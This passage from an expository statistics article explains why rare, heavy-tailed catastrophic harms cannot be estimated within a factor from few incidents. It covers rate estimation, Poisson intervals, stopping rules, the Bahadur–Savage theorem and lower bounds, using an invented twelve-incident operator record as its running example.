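# Estimating rare catastrophic harm from few incidents: guarantees within a factor and the tail conditions they need

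## What it means to estimate a risk within a factor

Some harmful events, such as cyber attacks, industrial accidents, earthquakes and wildfires, are rare and vary enormously in size. Many do little harm, a few do a great deal, and a single one can do more than all the others together. Insurers, safety regulators and plant operators have to estimate how much harm to expect from such events, often from a short list of past incidents. A *guarantee within a factor*, or relative guarantee, means that, with a stated probability, the estimate's error is at most a stated fraction of the true value. For rare and very unequal harms, no such guarantee exists without a condition on how often the largest values occur, because an event too rare to appear in the list can account for most of the average harm.

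### Rate, severity and expected harm

Risk estimates usually start by separating how often incidents happen from how bad they are. The *rate* is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, such as a year, a flight hour or a million uses. *Severity* is the harm from one incident, measured in deaths, money or some other unit that can be added across incidents. *Expected harm* is the rate times the mean severity.

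Insurers routinely do this calculation. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for actuaries, gives an example with 100,000 claims on 2 million units of exposure, a rate of 5 percent. One unit might be one house insured for one year. The claims cost $300 million, or $3,000 each on average, so the expected loss is 5 percent of $3,000, or $150 per unit. The textbook calls the $3,000 average the "severity". When harms are very unequal, it is safer to distinguish a single loss from the average loss and call the average the "mean severity".

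A rate means little without its denominator. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, defines the average probability of a failure per flight hour as the number of times the failure is expected to occur over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those airplanes are expected to fly. If the fleet doubles, the number of failures per year roughly doubles, but the rate per flight hour stays the same.

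In an invented example, an operator logs twelve incidents over six years, with losses of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 13, 30 and 110 million dollars. The losses total 180 million dollars, so the estimated rate is 2 incidents a year, the estimated mean severity is 15 million dollars, and the estimated expected harm is 30 million dollars a year. This last estimate is naive in that it uses the record's averages in place of the true values.

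The operator may also want to know the chance that an incident's loss exceeds some threshold. Three of the twelve losses were above 10 million dollars and one was above 100 million, which suggests chances of 1/4 and 1/12. None was above 500 million, so the same method gives a chance of zero, which hardly anyone would believe.

### Relative and additive guarantees

Write μ for the true value and μ̂ for the estimate. Huber (2017), in *An optimal (ε,δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables*, states the relative guarantee as

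P(|μ̂ − μ| > εμ) ≤ δ.

This means that the chance of the estimate missing the true value by more than a fraction ε of that value is at most δ. With ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, at least nine in ten estimates made this way fall between half the true value and one and a half times it. If the operator's estimate of 30 million dollars a year came from a procedure with ε = 1/2, and the procedure had not failed, the true figure would be between 20 and 60 million, which is what "within a factor of two" means here. An ε of 1 would put almost no limit on underestimation, since an estimate of zero would always pass.

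An additive guarantee replaces εμ with a constant η:

P(|μ̂ − μ| > η) ≤ δ.

Suppose the allowed absolute error η is 0.001. This is excellent for a probability of 0.3, since the error is at most a third of one percent of the true value. For a probability of 0.00001, it allows an error a hundred times the probability itself, so someone could meet it by answering "zero" without looking at any data. Jones (2017), in *A New Approximation Scheme for Monte Carlo Applications*, turns to relative error because absolute error loses its meaning as the mean becomes very small.

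The relative guarantee requires more observations. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) consider the simplest estimator of a probability p, the share of observations in which the event happens. They estimate that getting within 10 percent of p with 95 percent confidence takes roughly 480/p observations, which is 1,600 for p = 0.3 and 48 million for p = 0.00001.

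Ahn and colleagues also warn about δ, the chance that the guarantee fails. The conventional 5 percent may be far larger than the probability under study. Suppose a cautious person treats the catastrophe as certain whenever the guarantee fails. With p = 0.00001 and δ = 0.05, this person has to put the risk at about 0.05, which is five thousand times the true value and comes almost entirely from doubt about the estimate. Ahn and colleagues therefore suggest a δ no larger than about p. The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.00001 a little more than triples it.

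Relative guarantees suit expected harm well because they carry over when estimates are multiplied. If the rate and the mean severity are each right within a factor of 1.4, their product, the expected harm, is right within a factor of two. If each is right only within a factor of two, the product may be off by a factor of four. The product's chance of failure is at most the sum of the two estimates' chances, so two estimates with δ = 0.05 each give a product with δ = 0.1.

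Most of the theory comes from computing, where a researcher who wants a better estimate can run the simulation for longer. Jones distinguishes choosing how many samples to generate for a given ε and δ from deciding how confident to be in an estimate from existing data. The operator faces the second problem, because it has only twelve incidents and causing more to improve the estimate would be unacceptable.

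### Why decisions about rare harms need a factor

Safety spending is the clearest case. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), requires a protective measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE has no formula for "grossly", but its rules of thumb date back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They allow for costs up to 3 times the benefit for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high risks to the public. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, the multiplier applies to all the benefits before they are compared with the costs.

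Suppose a measure would halve the harm in the invented record. On the naive figure it saves 15 million dollars a year, and with a multiplier of 3 the operator should be ready to pay up to 45 million. That limit would be 22.5 million if the true expected harm were half the naive figure, and 90 million if it were double. The limit is therefore wrong by the same factor as the estimate. HSE lists the frequency of events and the number of deaths among the inputs companies are likely to know little about, and asks companies to vary such inputs to see whether the answer changes.

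Ratios also matter in insurance. In Werner and Modlin's example, the average premium is $200 and the expected loss is $150, which leaves $50 for expenses and profit. An insurer that underestimated the loss by a factor of two would pay out $300 for every $200 it took in. An error of $20 would be bearable on this policy, but it would be ten times the expected loss on a policy that covers a remote catastrophe and has an expected loss of $2.

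Regulators use very small risk thresholds when deciding whether to permit operation. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the origin of a well-known limit in aviation, at most one accident per billion flight hours from each failure condition that could kill. All of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, and a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 such conditions. A regulator relying on an estimate with an additive error of one in a million hours could approve a system a thousand times too dangerous. In nuclear power, NRC (1997), a paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites draft guidelines of 10⁻⁴ per reactor year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release of radioactivity. The FAA circular states that such numbers supplement engineering judgment and do not replace it.

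Not everyone needs the full guarantee. A company with yearly costs of 10 billion dollars may not care whether one small hazard adds 30 million or 60 million, so a bound on the absolute error is enough for its budget. A regulator may need only the half of the guarantee that rules out a serious underestimate, though "serious" will still mean a multiple of the limit.

### Distributions and their tails

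How accurate an estimate can be depends on the *distribution* of severity, which is the list of possible sizes and the chance of each. Nearly every method assumes that incidents are *independent draws from one distribution*, meaning that the chances never change and no incident affects the next. Twelve losses over six years meet this assumption only if the operator's business stayed much the same throughout and no incident set off another.

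The *mean* is the long-run average. A lottery ticket that pays $100 with a chance of 1 in 100 has a mean payout of $1. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 99 for this ticket. Variance depends on the unit (in cents it would be 10,000 times larger), so for relative error we use the *relative variance* c², the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 99 for the ticket and about 0.24 for the roll of a fair die.

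*Lecture 5* (Oveis Gharan and Li, 2017), a set of notes for an algorithms course, shows that the number of draws needed for a relative guarantee is proportional to c². Its example estimates the area of a shape inside a rectangle by throwing darts at random into the rectangle. If the shape fills a fraction p of the rectangle, c² is about 1/p, which is also the average number of throws needed to hit the shape once.

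The operator's twelve losses have a c² of about 3.9, which is small compared with the lottery ticket's. But the 110 million dollar loss alone accounts for 85 percent of the variance, and without it the operator would have computed a quite different c².

The *tail* of a distribution describes its largest values, and can be written as the chance P(X > x) that a loss X exceeds a large threshold x. A *heavy tail* falls more slowly than any exponential. If each 10 million dollars added to the threshold halves the chance, the tail is exponential, and a loss above 110 million is 1,024 times rarer than a loss above 10 million. If instead each doubling of the threshold halves the chance, the tail is heavy, and the larger loss is only 11 times rarer.

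The second tail is a power law: P(X > x) falls like x^(−1/ξ), where ξ is the *tail index*. A larger ξ means a heavier tail.

| Tail index ξ | Chance of exceeding 2x, as a share of the chance of exceeding x | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/16 | finite | finite |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | finite | infinite |
| 1 | 1/2 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.43 | 0.62 | infinite | infinite |

The mean of a loss equals the area under the curve P(X > x), which can be infinite. At ξ = 1, the strip under the curve from 2x to 4x is twice as wide as the strip from x to 2x and half as high, so every doubling of x adds the same area and the total is infinite. At ξ = 1/2, each doubling adds half as much area as the one before, so the total is finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives a simple example of an infinite mean. If you pick a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and divide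 1 by it, the result has an infinite mean.

Real tails need not be exact power laws. Chen and Wang use the looser condition of *regular variation*, under which the tail is a power law multiplied by a slowly changing factor L(x), meaning that L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for every t > 0. They describe the tail by α, which is 1/ξ. In the studies they collect, α is between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses and for nuclear accidents, between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquake losses, and near 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. The cyber and nuclear figures give a ξ of roughly 1.4 to 1.7, well above 1, the point beyond which the mean is infinite.

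For nuclear accidents, the estimated tail exponent has stayed fairly steady over time. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) divides incidents from 1957 to 2011 into five successive groups of 25 and finds exponents near 0.7 for losses above 30 million dollars. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean, whereas conventional safety analysis of the same plants, according to the paper, predicts a finite mean and variance. This is a more serious disagreement than one about the size of a finite mean.

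Real losses are finite, since there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this, but reply that models with an infinite mean often fit the observed losses better and that cutting them off at some limit can give misleading results. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) also concedes that nobody can be sure such a model generated any real set of data. Still, a fitted ξ above 1 indicates that the average loss over the range where the power law holds depends heavily on where that range ends.

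The same worry applies to the operator's record. Ten of the twelve losses are below the mean of 15 million dollars, and the largest makes up 61 percent of the total. Without it, the other eleven would average 6.4 million. The estimated rate of 2 losses a year depends only on how many losses there were, regardless of their size. The estimated annual loss of 30 million dollars is the rate times the mean, so it is subject to the errors in both. Which of these three estimates can the operator trust within a factor of two?

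## Estimating how often incidents happen

The rate is the most reliable of the three estimates because it uses only a count. Each trial, whether a flight, a day or one use of a product, counts as 1 if it ends in an incident and 0 otherwise. One missing incident therefore has little effect on the estimated rate, however severe it was. Adding an overlooked thirteenth incident would raise the operator's estimated rate from 2 a year to about 2.2, whether that incident cost 1 million dollars or 10 billion. If it cost 10 billion, adding it would also raise the estimated mean severity from 15 million dollars to 783 million.

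The relative variance c² leads to the same conclusion. For a rare incident with probability p per trial, c² is about 1/p, as in the dart example. Because the probability determines the variance, no separate condition on the tail is necessary. Two distributions of losses, however, can have the same mean and very different variances.

### Why the number of incidents sets the precision

Suppose an operator runs n independent trials and estimates p by p̂, the share that end in an incident. The *multiplicative Chernoff bound*, in the form that Ahn and colleagues use, limits the chance of a large relative error:

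P(|p̂/p − 1| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−npε²/3), for ε between 0 and 1.

The proof is short. Let S be the number of incidents, so that np is its expected value. For any t > 0, S reaches (1 + ε)np exactly when e^(tS) reaches e^(t(1+ε)np). By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its mean divided by that level. The mean of e^(tS) is (1 + p(e^t − 1))^n, which is at most exp(np(e^t − 1)). Setting t = ln(1 + ε) makes the resulting bound as small as possible:

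P(S ≥ (1 + ε)np) ≤ exp(−np[(1 + ε)ln(1 + ε) − ε]).

For ε up to 1, the expression in square brackets is at least ε²/3. A similar calculation bounds the chance that S is too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front. The proof works because each trial is either 0 or 1, which keeps the mean of e^(tS) finite. For losses with a heavy tail, that mean is infinite for every t > 0, so the proof does not apply.

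If the right-hand side of the Chernoff bound is to be at most δ, the number of trials must satisfy

n ≥ 3 ln(2/δ)/(ε²p).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,107/p. Multiplying both sides by p turns the number of trials into the expected number of incidents:

np ≥ 3 ln(2/δ)/ε².

The right-hand side does not depend on the probability. A hazard that occurs in 3 trials out of 10 needs about 3,700 trials, and one that occurs once in 100,000 needs about 111 million. In both cases the operator should expect about 1,107 incidents. Twelve incidents in a billion uses therefore determine a rate about as well, in relative terms, as twelve in a thousand.

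Other calculations give smaller numbers. For rare incidents, the standard deviation of p̂ is about p/√(np). Under a normal approximation, p̂ falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p with 95 percent probability, so keeping the error within 10 percent of p requires 1.96/√(np) = 0.1, or about 384/p trials. Ahn and colleagues quote a figure of roughly 480/p without a derivation, but their own Chernoff condition gives 1,107/p.

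Part of the gap comes from simplifying the bound to use the constant 3, which has to work for every ε up to 1. Keeping the full expression in square brackets reduces the requirement to about 762/p trials when ε = 0.1. Most of the remaining gap comes from using an exponential bound instead of the exact chance of a large error. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) starts from the normal approximation but also bounds its tail with an exponential, and the resulting formula, 2 ln(2/δ)/(ε²p), gives 738/p for rare incidents.

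For a large sample, 384/p is close to the truth. *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* (Huber, 2013) calculates that 37,550 trials, or about 376 incidents, would suffice if p were known to be 0.01. But the normal approximation carries no guarantee, and it is poor when the expected number of incidents is small. The Chernoff bound always holds, but with twelve expected incidents and δ = 0.05 it only limits the error to 96 percent of the true value. For a record as short as the operator's, an exact calculation is better than either.

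### Exact intervals for a small count

If incidents are independent and the rate is constant, the number of incidents in a given amount of exposure follows a *Poisson distribution*. When the expected number is μ, the chance of seeing exactly k incidents is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. An analyst can use this formula to find which values of μ are compatible with an observed count.

McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* explains how to calculate a confidence interval for the expected number of incidents, μ. The lower limit of a 95 percent interval is the value of μ at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5 percent chance of occurring. The upper limit is the value at which a count at least as low has a 2.5 percent chance. For twelve incidents, the limits are 6.20 and 20.96. Dividing these by six years gives a rate of about 1.0 to 3.5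 incidents a year.

The same method works for the operator's larger losses, since losses above a threshold are also incidents that it can count.

| Losses counted | Number in six years | 95% interval for the expected number | 95% interval per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 6.20 to 20.96 | 1.03 to 3.49 |
| Above $10 million | 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.10 to 1.46 |
| Above $100 million | 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 0.004 to 0.93 |
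| Above $500 million | 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 0.61 |

These intervals assume the operator chose the thresholds before seeing the losses. Anyone who sets a threshold just below the largest loss will always count one loss above it.

About a dozen incidents are enough to estimate a rate within a factor of two. With twelve incidents, the interval runs from just over half the observed count to 1.75 times it. With three, the upper limit is 14 times the lower one, and with one, it is about 220 times. Precision improves slowly after the first dozen because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count. Thirty incidents give an interval of 20.2 to 42.8, which is still slightly too wide for a factor of 1.4. To estimate the expected harm within a factor of two, the operator would need both the rate and the mean severity within a factor of 1.4. At 2 incidents a year, reaching that precision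 for the rate alone would take more than fifteen years.

The intervals are conservative. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows that they contain the true value more than 95 percent of the time, whatever that value is. Because counts are whole numbers, the chance of missing the true value stays below 2.5 percent on each side.

When no incidents have been observed, the usual approximate interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, shrinks to a single point at zero, wrongly implying that an incident is impossible. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, an article on estimating adverse effects, recommends exact calculations when the count is zero or only a few events.

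The chance of seeing no incidents is e^(−μ), which equals 5 percent when μ is about 3. By this *rule of three*, if no incidents have occurred, the rate is at most 3 divided by the exposure, with 95 percent confidence. For example, a thousand uses without an incident are compatible with a rate of up to 3 per thousand. The table has 3.69 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side, even though a lower limit of zero can never be too high. An operator who only wants an upper limit can use the rule of three and conclude that losses above 500 million dollars happen at most once every two years on average.

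This is a weak conclusion, and it puts only an upper limit on the rate. Six years without such a loss would be compatible with a true rate of one every three years or one every three thousand years. Establishing a very low limit also takes a very large amount of exposure. To show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a failure condition causes at most one accident per billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without such an accident.

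### Observing until enough incidents have occurred

The sample-size formula requires a number of trials that depends on p, which is unknown when the study is planned. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo integration with fixed relative precision*, point out that no number of trials fixed in advance can guarantee a bound on the relative error if p may be arbitrarily close to zero. For any number of trials, some values of p are so small that the trials will almost certainly contain no incident. With no incidents, the estimator must give the same estimate whether p is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, and no estimate is within 10 percent of both.

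The way around this is to fix the number of incidents and let the number of trials vary, so that a rarer hazard automatically gets a longer study. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) credits Haldane with first discussing the idea in 1945. Fifty years later, the computer scientists Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross turned it into a stopping rule with a full relative guarantee. Their rule continues until the number of incidents is at least

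1 + (1 + ε) · 4(e − 2) · ln(2/δ)/ε²

and then divides the number of incidents by the number of trials. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the study stops at the 1,167th incident.

The constant 4(e − 2), about 2.87, is larger than necessary. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) uses the unsimplified Chernoff expression and gives a method that stops at 839 incidents. Huber's 2013 method needs only about 385, close to the figure from the normal approximation, and its guarantee is exact.

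Huber's method replaces the count of trials with a total of random durations. It draws a duration for each trial from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and adds up the durations until the kth incident. If the total is R, the estimate is p̂ = (k − 1)/R. The durations up to the first incident, and from each incident to the next, add up to an exponential variable with mean 1/p. A smaller p therefore stretches the distribution of R without changing its shape. Multiplying R by p cancels this stretching, so p/p̂ = pR/(k − 1) has a gamma distribution with shape k and rate k − 1, whatever the value of p.

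Since p does not appear in this distribution, we can calculate the chance of a relative error above ε for each k and choose the smallest k for which it is at most δ. For ε = 1/2, this requires 10 incidents with δ = 0.1 and 17 with δ = 0.05. This approach leaves little room for improvement. Gajek and colleagues show that, for the hardest cases and as ε and δ become small, every method needs about 2 ln(1/δ)/(ε²p) trials on average, and that a rule of this kind achieves this average.

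Incidents in continuous time don't need the random durations, because at a constant rate the waiting times between incidents already follow an exponential distribution. If the operator had decided in advance to close its record at the twelfth incident, and that incident had come after six years, Huber's formula would give a rate of 11/6, or about 1.8 a year. The upper limit on the expected number of incidents would be 19.7 instead of 21.0, a negligible difference.

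With one incident, the stopping rule matters much more. Investigators often begin to study a hazard because an incident has just happened, so their record contains one however low the rate is. If they end the observation period at the first incident, the upper 95 percent limit on the rate is 3.7 divided by the exposure, compared with 5.6 divided by the exposure if they had fixed the period in advance. The naive estimate, one divided by the time to the first incident, has an infinite mean because that time can be arbitrarily short. Huber's method requires at least two incidents.

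### Exposure, drift and common causes

All of these calculations treat the exposure as known. StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval*, the documentation for a statistics program, gives an example with 14 events in 400 person-years, a rate of 0.035 per person-year. It divides the limits for the count by 400 person-years to get a confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.059. If the true exposure were 200 person-years, the estimate and both limits would double.

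The operator knows its record covers six years, but may be less sure how much customers used its product. Suppose it wants a rate per million uses and knows only that there were between 5 and 10 million uses. The lowest plausible rate is then 6.2 incidents in 10 million uses, or 0.62 per million, and the highest is 21 in 5 million, or 4.2 per million. The upper limit is nearly seven times the lower one, compared with 3.4 times when the number of uses is known. More incidents would narrow the Poisson interval without reducing the uncertainty about use. A longer record also doesn't correct for unreported incidents. If staff log only half of all incidents, the true rate is twice the estimate.

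The rate may also change during the record. Suppose three of the twelve incidents happened in the first three years and nine in the last three. The interval of 1.0 to 3.5 a year would still be valid for the average rate over the six years if the rate changed on a fixed schedule and the incidents were otherwise independent. But an operator planning for next year needs the current rate. The last three years alone give an interval of 1.4 to 5.7 a year, and the first three give 0.2 to 2.9.

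These two intervals overlap, so we can't tell from the record whether the rate changed. At a constant rate, each incident is equally likely to fall in either half of the period, and a split at least as uneven as nine to three has a chance of about 15 percent, so a tripling of the rate could easily be mistaken for chance. If the operator drops the older incidents, it reduces the bias from drift in the rate, but it has fewer incidents to work with and so gets a wider interval.

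The stopping rules have the same weakness. Gajek and colleagues require every trial to have the same expected value given everything that happened before it, though the trials need not be independent. A drifting rate violates this condition, and so does an incident that makes another more likely. Random swings in the rate, such as good and bad years, also make the count vary more than it would under a Poisson distribution, which McGill University's course notes call "extra-Poisson" variation.

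Incidents that share a cause can distort the estimate even more. A faulty batch of parts may produce several failures, and so may a flaw shared by every copy of a piece of software, such as an AI model. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, note that correlated observations can require drastically different sample sizes from independent ones. They describe simulation methods that test for dependence and skip strongly correlated observations until they have enough effectively independent ones. The operator cannot generate more incidents to replace skipped ones, but it can group its incidents by cause and count the causes.

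Suppose an investigation finds that the twelve incidents stem from four independent causes, each responsible for three. The exact interval for a count of four is 1.09 to 10.24, which gives 0.18 to 1.71 new causes a year. At three incidents per cause, that is about 0.5 to 5.1 incidents a year. The estimate is still 2 a year, but the upper limit is now more than nine times the lower one, so the operator can no longer trust the estimate to within a factor of two.

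Even this interval assumes that every cause produces exactly three incidents. If the four causes had produced 1, 1, 2 and 8 incidents, the record would be even less informative. The equivalent number of independent incidents is roughly the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared counts for each cause. That is 144/70, or about two, compared with four when each cause produces three incidents. The number of incidents per cause can vary enormously, and a cause capable of producing hundreds may not have appeared yet. In that case the rate becomes as hard to estimate as an average loss, because a single cause can add many incidents to the count, whereas each trial could previously add only 0 or 1.

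## Why the average harm cannot be bounded from the data alone

The operator's estimated mean severity of 15 million dollars could be far too low if a much larger loss was possible but happened not to occur.

Suppose each incident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 100,000 units of harm and otherwise does 1 unit. The true mean is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100,000, or about 101 units. An analyst who knows none of this records twenty incidents and averages their harm.

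The chance that none of the twenty losses is large is 0.999²⁰, or 98 percent. The average is then exactly 1, about a hundred times too low. Nearly all the remaining samples contain one large loss, and their average is (19 + 100,000)/20, or about 5,001, which is about fifty times too high. With two large losses, the average is about 10,001. The average of twenty incidents can therefore never be within a factor of two of the truth. The sample mean is still *unbiased*, since it would average out to about 101 over many repetitions, but the analyst has only one sample.

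The spread of the data does not reveal the danger either. The true relative variance c² of this hazard is about 980, but in 98 samples out of 100 all twenty losses are equal, so the sample's relative variance is zero and the hazard looks small and regular.

More data would solve the problem for these particular numbers, since ten thousand incidents would contain about ten large ones, enough for a rough estimate. But for any number of incidents n and any factor K, there is a hazard whose sample mean is almost always too low by a factor of K. Suppose the large loss has probability p = 0.01/n and size 1 + (K − 1)/p, and every other loss is 1. The true mean is exactly K, but at least 99 percent of samples contain no large loss and therefore have a mean of 1. With a million incidents and K = 1,000, the large loss has a chance of 1 in 100 million and a size of about 100 billion.

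Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation of a positive random variable*, makes the same point using a value that occurs with probability 1/n². For the operator's twelve incidents, that probability is 1 in 144. A $2.16 billion loss with that probability would roughly double the mean severity, from $15 million to $30 million. At 2 incidents a year, such a loss would happen once every 72 years on average, and 92 percent of twelve-incident records would not include one.

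### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

A cleverer formula than the average would not help. Compare the hazard above with a second one that always does exactly 1 unit of harm. A sample of twenty from the second hazard is always all 1s, and a sample of twenty from the first is all 1s 98 percent of the time. No single estimate based on twenty 1s can be within a factor of two of both the second hazard's average harm of 1 and the first's of 101. Reporting 1 is wrong in 98 percent of samples from the first hazard, and reporting 101 is always wrong for the second. Choosing between the two estimates at random still leaves at least a 49 percent chance of failure for one of the hazards.

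Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a much more general result. It concerns the class of distributions that the analyst regards as possible, and it requires three things of that class:

1. Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
2. Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
3. The class is *convex*: if it contains P and Q, it also contains every mixture of them, meaning a distribution that draws from P with probability 1 − w and from Q with probability w.

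Now let φ be any function of the sample with values between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a test rejects a hypothesis given those data. Across all distributions in the class with mean m, the expectation of φ has a highest and a lowest value that it can take or approach. By the theorem, neither value depends on m. In the worst case, therefore, the data do not help distinguish one mean from another.

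The lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* give a short proof. Take a distribution P with mean m, and let m′ be any other number. For a large whole number j, choose a distribution H in the class with mean m + j(m′ − m), and form the mixture

G = (1 − 1/j)P + (1/j)H.

The mean of G is (1 − 1/j)m + (1/j)(m + j(m′ − m)), which simplifies to m′. But the chance that all n draws from G come from P is (1 − 1/j)ⁿ, so

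E_G[φ] ≥ (1 − 1/j)ⁿ E_P[φ].

As j grows, the factor (1 − 1/j)ⁿ approaches 1, so the distribution of the samples barely changes, however far m′ is from m. The highest expectation of φ among distributions with mean m′ is therefore at least as high as among those with mean m. Swapping m and m′ gives the reverse inequality, so the two are equal. The same argument applied to 1 − φ shows that the lowest expectations are also equal.

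This rules out useful tests of the mean. If a test wrongly rejects a mean of zero at most 5 percent of the time, it also rejects at most 5 percent of the time when the mean is something else, so it does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5 percent of the time.

Confidence intervals have the same limitation. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates a corollary that if a procedure's interval contains the true mean at least 95 percent of the time for every distribution in the class, it must also contain any other given number at least 95 percent of the time. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, state that if the interval is certain to be finite under even one distribution in the class, its guaranteed coverage over the whole class is zero, which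 means that for some distributions it almost never contains the mean.

The theorem also covers procedures that decide after each observation whether to continue, as long as they are certain to stop eventually. So if losses have no upper limit, waiting for more incidents gives no guarantee for the average harm like the one stopping rules gave for the rate.

### Finite variance, t-intervals and the bootstrap

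The theorem still applies if we assume that the variance is finite, or even that every moment is finite. (The k-th moment is the average of the k-th power.) The class of all distributions that satisfy either assumption meets the theorem's three conditions. The two-point hazard has only two possible values, so all its moments are finite.

A finite variance can be arbitrarily large. In the proof, if H puts all its weight on one value, moving the mean from m to m′ adds roughly j(m′ − m)² to the variance. This amount is finite for every j but grows without limit as j increases.

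In *Statistical Inference in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, Davidson (2010) constructs a family of distributions with a mean of zero and all moments finite. In one member of the family, a draw equals 999,000 with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with mean −1,000 and standard deviation 1. In 98 percent of samples of twenty, all the values lie close to −1,000, and a t-test rejects the true mean of zero with overwhelming confidence. As the rare value becomes rarer and larger, the chance of a wrong rejection approaches 1.

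Davidson shows that the argument fails if the analyst knows a numerical bound K on the average of |X|^(1+θ), for a stated θ above zero. Suppose a remote value d has probability w. It contributes wd to the mean and wd^(1+θ) to the moment. If the moment is at most K, the contribution to the mean is at most K/d^θ, which shrinks as d grows. Values far enough away therefore cannot move the mean much, and nearer values can do so only if they are common enough to appear in a large sample.

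The analyst can't estimate the bound K from the same data. The variance, for example, is an average of squared distances from the mean, so a rare value can distort the sample variance even more than the sample mean. The analyst also can't just assume a very large K to be safe. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) points out that the width of a valid interval must grow without limit as the assumed bound on the variance grows.

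Textbook intervals are computed without this step. The *t-interval* is the sample mean plus or minus a multiple of s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation. For any one distribution with finite variance, its coverage approaches the stated 95 percent as n grows. But the n required depends on the distribution, and no single n is large enough for all of them. With twenty draws from the two-point hazard, s is zero 98 percent of the time and the interval shrinks to the single point 1, which misses the true mean, so the real coverage is 2 percent.

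The course notes *Lower confidence bounds for the mean via Markov's Inequality* report a simulation of a similar failure in the other direction. About 99.9 percent of the values equal 1, and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A t-based lower limit should have been at or below the true mean 95 percent of the time, but it was in only 2.3 percent of samples of 25 and 32 percent of samples of 400. The simulation's code omits the division by √n, which makes its limits too low, so correct t-limits would have been valid no more often.

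The *bootstrap* draws many new samples, with replacement, from the observed losses and uses the spread of their means as an interval. If all twenty observed losses are 1, every resampled loss is also 1. Resampling the operator's record can produce many different averages, but no resampled loss can exceed 110 million dollars, the largest loss in the record.

Knowing the range of the losses doesn't make normal-theory or bootstrap intervals reliable. Romano and Wolf consider values known to lie between 0 and 1, and put a tiny probability p on 1 and the rest on 0. Nearly every sample then consists only of zeros, so the bootstrap interval contains only zero and misses the true mean, p. Over all distributions on this range, the guaranteed coverage of both kinds of interval is still zero. Other methods do give valid intervals when the range is known.

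### Lower bounds without a tail condition

Harm cannot be negative, so the theorem's second condition fails and the analyst can still get a lower bound on the average harm, though not an upper one. In the proof, the remote distribution H has mean m + j(m′ − m). If m′ is above m, this mean is positive and the proof still works. If m′ is below m, the mean becomes negative once j is large enough, which is impossible for a distribution of harms. Even mixing in completely harmless incidents with weight 1/j lowers the mean by only the fraction 1/j. Rare events can therefore raise the average harm enormously but lower it only slightly.

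The data alone cannot give a reliable finite upper limit on the mean. Suppose a procedure gives an upper limit U that is at or above the true mean at least 95 percent of the time, for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean. Take a mild distribution P and any number m′ above its mean. Mixing P with a very rare, enormous loss can raise the mean to m′ while leaving the samples almost exactly the same. U can fall below m′ in at most 5 percent of samples from the mixture, so the same is true of samples from P. This holds for every m′, however large, so U must be infinite in at least 95 percent of samples from P.

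Markov's inequality is enough to give a lower limit on the mean severity μ. The sample mean X̄ is never negative and its expected value is μ, so the chance that it reaches μ/α is at most α. With probability at least 1 − α, μ is therefore greater than αX̄. For the operator's record, the lower limit at 95 percent confidence is 0.05 × 15 million, or 0.75 million dollars. The calculation doesn't use the number of incidents or require them to be independent.

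Markov's lower bound on the mean sometimes fails, as any 95 percent limit may. When twenty draws from the two-point hazard include one large loss, the bound is about 250, above the true mean of 101. This failure occurs in about 2 percent of samples, within the 5 percent allowed.

An analyst who uses only the sample mean can hardly improve on this. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (Phan and Learned-Miller, 2026) gives the best possible lower limit of this kind for independent draws, which is the total loss times 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n). For the twelve incidents in the record, the limit is 0.77 million dollars. It comes from the worst case, a hazard that costs 180 million dollars with a chance of 0.43 percent per incident and nothing otherwise. Under that hazard most incidents would cause no loss, but all twelve in the record did, so using the individual losses should give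 a higher limit.

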